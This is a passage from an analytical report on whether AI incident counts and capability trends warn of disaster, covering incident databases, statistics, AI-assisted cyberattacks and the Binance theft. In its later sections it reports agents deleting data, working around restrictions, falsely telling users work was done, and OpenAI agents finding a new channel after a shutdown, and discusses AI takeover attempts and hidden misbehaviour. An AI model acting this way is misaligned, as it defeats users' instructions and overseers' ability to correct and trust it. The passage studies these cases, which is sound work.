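OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) is much broader. Software collects news stories in many languages, and AI writes the summaries and explains why each event is an incident or a hazard. By mid-September 2026 the monitor had about 17,000 entries. Eight of the 16 latest were hazards, and four of those only reported people's statements: a bank's chief executive and a central banker warned about AI, experts in Beijing called for talks, and two commentators argued about bitcoin. Two neighbouring entries seem to cover the same Anthropic announcement about misuse of its models. Another combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Stanford HAI uses only the entries labelled as incidents, which removes the warnings but not the duplicates.

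The MIT incident tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database by severity, by risk category under EU law and by effect on national security. Because the tracker and the database share the same reports, a rise in both is only one piece of evidence.

### Old events in new entries

*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that many concern older events. Readers can count these from the listed dates and use Atherton's February roundup for comparison.

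| Period | Entries added | Events from the same three months | Earlier events | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 62 | 45 | 1 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 56 | 88 | 4 |

Additions rose by 37%, while the number of events that happened in the period itself fell by about 10%. The count for the later period will grow as more reports come in, so the fall isn't evidence that AI became safer. But the dates don't support the conclusion that the summer of 2026 was much worse than the previous winter, which is what someone who saw only the totals would think.

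Fifteen of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton noticed fake videos around its election, then worked backwards through the local press to find cases that foreign media had missed. He had searched other Balkan media in a similar way between February and April. These searches make the database more complete, but they also mean that one editor's interest can produce a cluster of entries.

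Publicity can also raise the count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham, Taiye Chen and colleagues, describes one case. Atherton wrote in the February roundup that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a story about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and called the blog post a study. If coverage like this leads to more entries, it creates positive feedback in the reporting of harm rather than in the harm itself.

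### Whether the totals are accelerating

Stanford HAI's AI Index records 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The total was below 100 in every year before 2022. The count grew by a factor of 1.56 from 2023 to 2024 and 1.55 from 2024 to 2025, so the growth rate was high but did not increase.

Logarithms make it easier to test this, because steady growth adds the same amount to the logarithm of the count every year. The change in that amount is

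ln(362/233) − ln(233/149) = 0.441 − 0.447 ≈ −0.01

If incidents are independent, the logarithm of a count N has a variance of about 1/N. The 2024 total appears in both terms, so its variance has four times the weight:

standard error = √(1/149 + 4/233 + 1/362) ≈ 0.16

The 95% range for the change therefore runs from about −0.33 to +0.31, which means the second year's underlying growth factor could have been anywhere from 0.72 to 1.37 times the first year's. Clustering would widen the range further. Abraham and colleagues found 1.85 times as much variation in their deepfake data as independent incidents would produce, and the same excess here would raise the standard error to 0.22.

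Three yearly totals are too few to rule out even a finite-time singularity, in which the incident rate would grow without limit as a particular date approached. If the rate were inversely proportional to the time left before January 1, 2027, the best-fitting curve would give 154, 218 and 372 incidents for the three years, which is well within chance variation of the real totals. This curve and the steady one are almost the same up to 2025 and then separate quickly, so newer data can help distinguish them. The next table compares both curves with the number of entries in Atherton's roundups, starting with the one published in November 2025.

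| Period | Entries added | Steady growth predicts | Singularity on January 1, 2027 predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 99 | 104 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 110 | 129 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 123 | 171 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 137 | 252 |

Over the whole year the database gained 466 entries. Steady growth would have produced 469 and the singularity 656, so this singularity fits poorly. A longer comparison gives a similar growth rate. Atherton counted 46 new entries in August and September 2024, or 23 a month. By the summer of 2026 the rate was 49 a month, an increase of about 53% a year.

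A milder acceleration remains possible. Additions hardly grew between the second and third periods and then rose by 36%. This change in log growth, 0.30 with a standard error of 0.23, is not statistically significant. Even if it were, it would be weak evidence of acceleration because so many of the new entries came from searches of old news.

The quarterly comparison also has two flaws. The AI Index apparently dates incidents by when they happened, because it revises the totals for past years, whereas the roundups date them by when an editor created the entry. The more serious flaw is that editors can process only so many cases, so if incidents accelerated, the database might keep growing at 50% a year while the backlog grew rapidly. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) describes the database's need for money, and more money would presumably mean more entries. The slides for *The Next 6,173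 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), shown at a workshop in May 2026, included the line "We are approaching an infinity" about misuse. If cases of misuse are becoming too numerous to list one by one, the count will increasingly depend on how many hours the editors work.

Entries added late can also create an acceleration in the counts for past years. Of the entries added to the database in the summer of 2026, 41 concern events in 2025, four in 2024 and three in 2023. Adding them to the AI Index series gives 152 incidents for 2023, 237 for 2024 and 403 for 2025, so the growth factors become 1.56 and 1.70 and growth is no longer steady. The difference between the factors could still easily be due to chance, but a single quarter's additions produced it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns about such revisions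 and notes that the real number of incidents is probably higher.

The OECD's monitor shows a steeper rise in absolute terms, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. However, the OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is an odd measure because news about a product launch can lower it without preventing any harm, but its fall does suggest that much of the increase in incidents comes from journalists writing more about AI.

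Surveys don't depend on press coverage. In one by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may be becoming more frequent at firms that already had them without spreading to others, or those firms may have become better at noticing them. Two years of data aren't enough to tell which.

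### Severe incidents alone

Most entries in these lists describe scams, fake images or invented legal citations, which have little obvious connection with a disaster. Counting only severe incidents would be more relevant, but there would be far fewer to count. Suppose there were two severe incidents one year, three the next and five the year after. The standard error for the change in log growth would be 1.4, so even a sixteenfold rise in the growth factor would not be statistically significant.

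Judging by their titles, only two of the 148 latest entries describe a possible role for AI in an event that killed more than 50 people. One is the Minab strike, and the other is the 2023 earthquake in Turkey, when Google's alert system reportedly underestimated the shaking and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake would have happened without the alert system, so AI wasn't a necessary cause of the disaster.

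Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles by severity. The simple count had no significant trend (p = 0.78), while the weighted series rose slightly (p = 0.08). That might be an early hint that incidents are getting worse, but the severity scale is poor. It measures effects on national security, and none of the known fatal crashes are in its top category. Only three of the 75 incidents reach even the second-highest level: a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driving software, and an accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian.

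Those three cases show how easily a few severe incidents can suggest an acceleration. The first two were 41 months apart. The paper dates the third, the Cruise accident, to January 2023 in one place, which makes the second gap 20 months. If each gap keeps shrinking by the same proportion, the singularity falls in August 2024. Elsewhere the paper gives the correct date, October 2023, which moves the singularity five years later, to August 2029.

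### Self-driving cars, where two counts exist

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with these reports, which don't depend on press coverage. They hoped to place each month in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", as health agencies do for epidemics.

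The two counts were very weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The paper gives the length of the comparison as 85 months, but its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

The two counts put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

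κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. This test puts the database at somewhat of a disadvantage because it had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were assigned to the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which never applied to the official data, so agreement was impossible. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times. Some of the disagreement comes from what each list includes, since the database covers the whole world and includes Tesla's driver-assistance software, while the official count covers only test vehicles in California. But a public count that doesn't follow the collisions is of little use as a warning sign, whatever the reason.

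In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after the accident with the pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But over the next six months, incidents involving self-driving cars became slightly more frequent in the AI Incident Database, though not significantly so. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to the press coverage. An analyst who relied on the database could have concluded that the danger was growing just after Cruise had taken its cars off the road.

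Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while test cars drove 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Abraham and colleagues suggest that wider deployment rather than growing danger explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the data are also consistent with a rise of about 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years. The incidents also come from many places while the miles come only from California, so expansion into other states would raise the apparent rate even if the cars were equally safe.

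The paper concludes that experts should read the reports and decide the phase themselves. As an example, it uses incidents from the database to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. Reading the cases seems better than feeding monthly totals into an algorithm. But the researchers already knew the industry's history, and the turning points they found were changes in how many cars were on the road. A proper test would give the reports to experts who hadn't seen the official data, preferably while events were still unfolding.

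### Deepfakes and the missing denominator

Many more incidents involve deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or voices), but there is no official count of them. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They modelled the number expected each month from the availability of deepfake software, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time, then looked for abrupt changes in the difference between the actual and expected numbers.

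They found a step up in March 2022. They call the 60 months before it dormant, and in the 43 months after it the adjusted series averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean. No month counted as an "active outbreak". If this is right, deepfake incidents rose to a higher level without the accelerating build-up we would expect from Sornette's theory.

But the method makes such a build-up hard to see. The trend over time included a quadratic term, which lets growth speed up or slow down, and its estimate was positive (0.068, standard error 0.035, p = 0.055). Of all these counts, this result comes closest to evidence of acceleration, and it is based on 103 months of data instead of three yearly totals. The study subtracted the trend before looking for an outbreak, which removed most of any acceleration. It also assigned phases using the average of each long segment, so a brief outbreak within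 the 43 months could easily have been missed.

The date of the step is also uncertain. The paper's main analysis puts it in March 2022, but one of its checks, which makes the same assumption about how fast software becomes obsolete, puts it in September 2021. The paper links the step to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023.

The measure of exposure is the weakest part. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and bookmark projects by starring them. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months. People can star a program without using it. Fraudsters who pay for a commercial voice-cloning service may never visit GitHub, and a program can gain stars because of the same news stories that bring incidents into the database.

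Converting the star totals to a scale from 10 to 100 also limits growth in measured exposure to a factor of 10. If the true total had grown 200-fold, the remaining factor of 20 would have to appear elsewhere in the model, such as in a rising trend. The possible acceleration might therefore come from the rescaling.

The choice matters most at the end of the series. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the most of any period in the study. But in a more detailed version of the analysis, the adjusted risk for those months was close to its long-run average, because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the risk had really returned to normal or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

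The paper also credits TikTok's stricter policy of August 2020 with a significant fall in deepfake risk. There were about 0.3 incidents a month at the time, so the three months before and after the policy would each contain about one incident, which is far too few to judge a policy by.

### Forecasts of the count

Abraham and colleagues also forecast future incidents, using self-driving data up to February 2025 and deepfake data up to September 2025. When they published in April 2026, the forecast period had ended for self-driving cars and was about half over for deepfakes. Nobody sealed these forecasts in advance, so they are a weaker test than the Axial Seamount forecasts, but later entries in the database still allow a rough check.

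For self-driving cars, the model predicted 0.8 incidents a month until February 2026, with an upper limit of 2.5. Entries since that prediction include at least four incidents in December 2025 and four more in January 2026. If 0.8 were the true average, a month with four or more would occur about once every nine years. The model assumed the count would return to its long-run average and didn't allow for companies putting many more robotaxis on the road.

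For deepfakes, the results differed greatly between three models. December 2025 is a convenient month to check because several rounds of additions have covered it. At least nine incidents from that month have "deepfake" in their titles, and the total is about 20 with other AI-generated images and videos used to deceive or harass.

| Model | Forecast per month | 95% range | Narrow count, 9 | Broad count, about 20 |
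|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, which expects the count to level off | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | inside | outside |
| Prophet, which extends the recent trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | outside | inside |
| Gaussian process, which expects a decline | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | outside | outside |

The forecast of a decline was wrong for that month on either definition. Which of the other two forecasts fits better depends on what counts as a deepfake. Late entries will probably raise both counts. The researchers corrected for delay using the fact that 97.7% of deepfake incidents since 2021 had a report within four months, but this seems to measure how long a news story took to appear, not how long an editor took to add the incident to the database. In early 2026, editors were still adding Croatian deepfakes from 2023 and 2024.

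### How new laws will change the count

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk and general-purpose AI systems to notify regulators of serious incidents. California's SB 53 already imposes a similar duty, and New York's RAISE Act will soon do the same. These laws should reveal incidents that companies now keep private, but they will also prevent direct comparison between earlier and later counts in every existing series.

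Self-driving cars give an idea of how large the break could be. Abraham and colleagues used data with 793 collision reports from California's mandatory system, while the AI Incident Database had 75 incidents involving self-driving vehicles worldwide. If the database's editors had started adding every official report, its count of self-driving incidents could have risen about tenfold with no increase in collisions.

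Several reporting laws in a row could even make a constant incident rate look like it is accelerating. Suppose there are always 1,000 incidents a year and the press finds 5% of them. A first law covers 50 of these incidents, and a second law, a year later, covers another 200. Companies report 80% of the incidents that a law covers.

| Year | Incidents that happen | Incidents that a law covers | Incidents on record | Growth factor |
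|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | |
| 2 | 1,000 | 50 | 88 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 250 | 238 | 2.7 |

There is a serious possibility that growth in recorded AI incidents will speed up even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Jurisdictions are introducing reporting duties one after another, and those in larger jurisdictions may cover more incidents than the early ones.

New reporting deadlines distort the count in a different way. If, for example, ten incidents happen each month and usually come to light six months later, a law might require companies to report new ones within 15 days. For the next five or six months, reports of old incidents would keep arriving alongside reports of new ones, so the monthly count would double to 20 before falling back to ten. An analyst might mistake the rise for a warning and then conclude from the fall that the law had worked, even though the rate of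 incidents had stayed the same.

The public lists might also include fewer incidents than regulators know about. If companies' reports stay confidential, a database that relies on the press could fail to record the change at all, or could record it in bursts whenever a regulator publishes a summary. Abraham and colleagues propose legal protection for companies that disclose near misses, which would also raise the count.

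To help distinguish the effect of a new reporting law from a real rise in incidents, a database could mark each entry that exists only because of a legal duty to report, and keep a separate count of incidents that came from the press. If only the mandatory count jumps when the law takes effect, the law is the likely cause, but if incidents outside the law's scope rise as well, the increase deserves more attention. Collecting data on use would also help. California's rules for self-driving cars required companies to report mileage along with collisions, which made it possible to calculate a collision rate. A law that requires only incident reports would improve the count but wouldn't provide the data needed for a rate.

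## Case reports of AI misuse and of agents acting against instructions

The cases closest to a disaster should be more relevant than the totals in public lists, if there are enough of them to form a series. They include cases where people used AI to attack others and cases where AI agents did things their users had told them not to do.

### Four cyberattacks

In the incident reports that MIT classifies, the share of incidents that somebody caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025. Some of the best-documented cases of misuse are cyberattacks, because developers can see what attackers ask their models to do. Anthropic described the first two attacks below in threat reports from August and November 2025.

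| Start or discovery | Targets | Known damage | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services | stolen data, with ransom demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000 | helped break in, chose which data to steal and wrote the demands |
| September 2025 | about 30 companies and government agencies | a few successful intrusions | 80 to 90% of the work |
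| December 2025 | nine Mexican government agencies | theft of large amounts of private data | coding agents exploited weaknesses in the agencies' systems |
| October 2026 | Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | theft of about $6.3 billion | attackers hijacked the exchange's own AI tools |

The damage seems to rise steeply across the four attacks, but AI's role does not grow with it. AI carried out most of the espionage campaign of September 2025 and apparently did much less in the Binance theft. The gaps between the attacks also lengthen, from about two months to three and then ten, so the attacks became less frequent. Neither pattern is good evidence of a trend, because these are only four of the cases that somebody noticed and made public, and a different four could easily show the opposite.

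The share of the work done by AI is also a poor guide to whether an attack needed AI. In the September campaign, the AI made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work, and a skilled group might have carried out the campaign by hand, only more slowly. But an attack in which AI does 1% of the work could fail without it.

Threat reports may also miss a growing share of attacks. In mid-November 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the newsletter of the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called attacks run by AI agents "the new normal". Two weeks later, it quoted the centre's finding that these attacks are faster, more persistent and cheap, but exploit no new weaknesses. Some attackers use open models, which they can run on their own computers, or buy access from illegal resellers. Developers can't report misuse they can't see, so their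 lists of cases could stop growing while attacks multiply.

### Whether the Binance theft was an AI-caused disaster

Hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) dates the theft to October 29, and Randall's *Binance hack* (2026) reports that it was blamed on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to Binance's account in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers used a tampered download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the computers of engineers who worked on its wallets.

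The loss is far above the $1 billion threshold. AiSeek's *Binance says about $6.3 billion was stolen in the largest crypto hack* (2026) reports that $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted. Even if Binance recovers all of that, about $3.5 billion would still be missing. The company replenished 98% of the affected token assets within two days, but that presumably moved the loss from its customers to Binance.

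It is much less clear whether AI was a necessary cause. Fake recruitment and a tampered download don't require AI, so the hijacked tools may have been a small part of an otherwise ordinary attack. But the attack could still have depended on those tools, even if every other step was ordinary.

The group's record is better evidence that it could have carried out the theft without AI. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor for the previous record theft, of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and AI had no known role in it. So the group can steal more than $1 billion without AI, though it might not have found another way into Binance.

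The answer also depends on whether "without AI" means that Binance had no such tools or that it used ordinary software with the same access. With no such tools, the attackers would have lost one of their routes, but they might have hijacked ordinary software instead. The comparison with ordinary software seems fairer, because a sign of AI disasters should involve something specific to AI. AI would then be a necessary cause only if the attackers exploited something that ordinary software doesn't do, such as following instructions hidden in a document.

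A strict reader can therefore still count no AI-caused disasters, while the lenient count rises from three to four. The choice of count affects how far any alarm can be trusted. Someone who counts only the Binance theft would have one disaster in the four years since ChatGPT's release, and would estimate a 22% chance of a disaster in any one year. Someone who counts nothing could reasonably assume a 1% chance. The sign from the earlier example, which precedes 90% of disasters, would be right about 72% of the time at the 22% base rate, but only 8% of the time at the 1% base rate.

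The theft followed a build-up that an outsider probably could not have seen. AiSeek reports that the campaign began in June, so Binance had more than four months to notice the intruders. Any warning would have been in its own network logs and recruitment messages, not in a public list of AI incidents.

### A series that accelerated and then fell

There is a time series of reports of agents acting against instructions. It comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The observatory's study *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social network X for signs of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. The study also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an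 instruction.

The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts that mentioned AI and a problem or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A second model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9 and kept the 895 that scored at least 5. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

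The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. The other 314 incidents, from the 88 days between, make it possible to test for acceleration. The table compares the counts with the best-fitting exponential curve and with a curve that has a finite-time singularity, meaning that its rate is inversely proportional to the time left before March 31, 2026, and becomes infinite on that date.

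| Period | Incidents | Exponential growth | Singularity on March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12 (32 days) | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| November 13 to February 8 (88 days) | 314 | 354 | 316 |
| February 9 to March 12 (32 days) | 319 | 294 | 318 |

The singularity model fits the three totals almost perfectly. If the incidents were independent, steady exponential growth would produce a mismatch as large as the one in the table less than once in 1,000 times. If they clustered as much as the deepfake cases in the AI Incident Database, it would produce one about once in 70 times. This acceleration is clearer than any in the general incident counts, but a sudden jump in February, when developers released several new agents, could produce much the same totals.

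The forecast it implies was wrong. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on the observatory's August update, the rate peaked at 10.5 incidents a day in March and had halved by June, when there were 158 incidents, or 5.3 a day. No known disaster involving disobedient agents occurred at the end of March. The Minab strike of February 28 is weak support for the forecast, because nobody has reported that an agent disobeyed anyone there.

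In July the count nearly doubled, to 306, and in the 30 days to August 7 it averaged 11.3 a day, a record. That is 8% above the March peak, a difference that chance could easily produce. Incidents had returned to their level of four months earlier, but the June and July counts alone would suggest a rapid increase.

### Use, attention and errors

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for growing attention. Over the five months, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. Both are much smaller than a factor of 4.9, so more complaining about AI does not seem to explain the whole increase.

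Neither comparison accounts for how much people used AI. Several popular agents came out during those months, and if people gave agents five times as many tasks, the incident rate per task would not have risen. A shift from chatbots to agents could also raise the share of posts with good evidence, because an agent that deletes a file leaves a log that its user can screenshot. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't supply the number of tasks. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports the observatory's warning that its counts depend on how widely people use AI and how willing they are to post about it.

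The scoring model also adds uncertainty. Its scores agreed with human reviewers slightly better than the reviewers agreed with each other, but the comparison used only 52 posts. If the model wrongly passed one post in 400, about 459 of the 895 would be mistakes, and 52 posts are far too few to detect an error rate that low. A constant error rate could not explain the growth, though, because the mistakes would have risen only as fast as the number of posts it scored.

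Most of the incidents were also minor. Of the 698, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9. The scores measure the strength of the evidence as well as the seriousness of the behaviour. Agents deleted data, worked around restrictions and told users they had finished work they had not done. In one case an agent gave away cryptocurrency worth about $270,000, about 1/3,700 of the financial threshold for a disaster. The most serious case is a lawsuit linking a chatbot to a murder and suicide, but it is not clear that the chatbot was scheming.

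Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that many of the more serious harms may have come from misunderstanding rather than disobedience. This matters for any forecast because better models should misunderstand less, so such incidents might become rarer, while a model that really pursued its own goals would become more dangerous as it improved.

The series does include events that other lists miss. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of these cases, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) groups the 300 or so incidents of July into a single entry.

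### Catalogues and warning levels

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a group that tests models for AI companies, contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen come from the group's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. The group grades each case on deception and on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task.

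The catalogue is useful for judging severity but can't show a trend. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on three of its models, with 13 for one, seven for another and one for the third. These differences could easily reflect how much the company wrote about each model. The group also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only the most interesting. It warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

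In the summer of 2026, several agents went outside their tests and affected real systems. Scientific American reports that agents at OpenAI shared information with one another through an internal system for weeks, and found another way to do so after the company shut the first one down. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the National Cyber Security Centre, objects that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. If he is right, the incidents are weak evidence of a single connected series, because fixing one cause would not fix the others.

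The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, uses warning levels instead of incident counts. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines five levels, numbered 0 to 4. At Level 1, signs of lost control appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's incidents at Level 2.

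A scale like this is harder to inflate than a count, since a hundred more screenshots of the same behaviour would not raise the level. But CLTR's cases from the previous winter already seem to meet the description of Level 2, and isolated incidents are almost inevitable with enough agents in use. The level describes what has happened, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of a disaster because nobody knows how often Level 2 leads to anything worse.

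### Would the most dangerous systems give a warning?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think the worst disaster would come without a usable warning. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that wanted to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. They conclude that any earlier disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

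They add that danger need not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as an ape a tenth of the way to being human does not get a tenth of the way to the moon. Incidents might therefore stay small until the disaster itself, which would be a dragon-king without the build-up that Sornette expects.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that the real danger was bad users, and that they must hurry to build better AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that engineers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA traced the probable causes and changed its designs, but AI developers can't yet trace a model's behaviour to its causes. They mostly retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

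Other writers expect early AI attempts to seize power to be clumsy. Their central premise is that if many AI systems want to seize power, the first to try will be the one that most overestimates its chances. For example, success might really take ten years of preparation, while the systems' estimates of that time have a standard deviation of two years.

| Systems guessing independently | Average time before the first attempt |
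|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years |
| 3 | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years |

With 1,000 systems, the first attempt would come far too early and probably fail, and people would have years to react. But this result depends on the systems guessing independently, and copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake. If the correlation between their guesses were 0.9, the first of 1,000 attempts would come after about eight years on average, only slightly earlier than with three independent systems. The argument also assumes that abilities grow slowly enough for weak systems to act before strong ones exist. If one system improved very quickly, there might be no period in which AI could do frightening damage and still fail.

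Cases so far support the expectation that AI agents will misbehave clumsily, at least for current systems. Hundreds of agents have disobeyed in ways that ordinary users noticed. In the catalogue of 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, but no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, none of these agents was trying to take over the world, and we can learn little about an agent that plans for years from one that ignores an instruction in order to finish a task.

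The catalogue's most reassuring finding, the absence of successful concealment, is weaker than it looks, because an agent that had hidden its behaviour successfully would not be in the catalogue. Repeated fixes could make this problem worse, because if developers correct every failure they see, the remaining failures will increasingly be ones they can't see. A falling incident rate could then mean either safer systems or better-hidden misbehaviour.

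The public response so far partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares. People have reacted to incidents, but mostly with narrow repairs. The software company Replit changed its product after a widely discussed failure by its agent. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that after the theft, Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers. These repairs were sensible but don't address the danger of a much more capable system. A larger disaster might prompt a broader response, particularly if politicians already had a plan. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and point out that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the shock to do so.

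Both sides can expect more failures by weak systems over the next few years. They disagree about whether those failures would resemble the dangerous case closely enough, and come early enough, for anyone to learn the right lesson. More incidents like those seen so far can't settle that disagreement.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

A good warning sign can look useless if people respond to it. Suppose that, if nobody acted, disaster would follow 20% of alarms and 5% of similar periods without an alarm, so the risk is four times as high after an alarm. If people act on every alarm and prevent three-quarters of the disasters that would have followed, only 5% of alarms end in disaster, the same rate as for periods without an alarm. An analyst who ignored the response would conclude that the sign had no value.

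Existing records already leave out the harm that intervention prevented. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the attacks of July and September 2025, so nobody knows how much more damage the attackers would have done with them. It is just as easy to overcount prevented disasters, since a developer that responds to every alarm could claim to have prevented a hundred that were never going to happen.

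For minor failures, an experiment could separate false alarms from incidents that pausing prevented. A company might pause its agents after a randomly chosen half of its alarms and let them continue under normal supervision after the rest. If incidents were equally common in both groups, with enough alarms to detect a difference, pausing would not be helping. If they were more common where the agents continued, the company could use those cases to estimate how accurate the alarm was. It would be unethical to run this experiment on alarms about failures that could kill thousands of people.

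For serious dangers, forecasters could instead predict something that responding to the warning would uncover rather than prevent. The NRC can confirm that a backup generator is broken without waiting for a meltdown. An alarm at Binance in August could have named the engineers' computers as the likely point of entry. If investigators had found an intruder there, the alarm would have been right about the intrusion even if no theft followed. The investigators would still have had to estimate how likely the intruder was to reach the money, and to record the searches that found nothing.

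## Jumps in measured AI capability

Testers can measure a model's capabilities before its release, when it can't yet have caused any incidents among the public, so capability data could give an earlier warning than incident counts. Capability data also don't depend on someone noticing a failure and writing about it. The warning is less useful if capability jumps unpredictably than if it follows a curve that forecasters can extend.

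### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known growth series comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, to establish how long each one takes a person. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as

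P = 1/[1 + (T/h)^β]

P is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time T, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, P is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually works through these tasks several times faster than a person does.

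From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) added more long tasks to the series and found a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the years since 2023. The old set of tasks would have given about 5.4 months for the same years, so part of the change comes from the new tasks.

Two measures of AI hacking skills also began rising faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security experts.

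| Series | Slower doubling time | Faster doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, mostly software | 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 4.3 months (since 2023) |
| AISI, cyber | 8 months (estimated in November 2025) | 4.7 months (since late 2024, estimated in February 2026) |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | 9.8 months (since 2019) | 5.7 months (since 2024) |

The research group Epoch AI found something similar with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In December 2025 the group estimated that the best score had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The index can't show whether growth is exponential, though, because its units are arbitrary, and stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into a curve.

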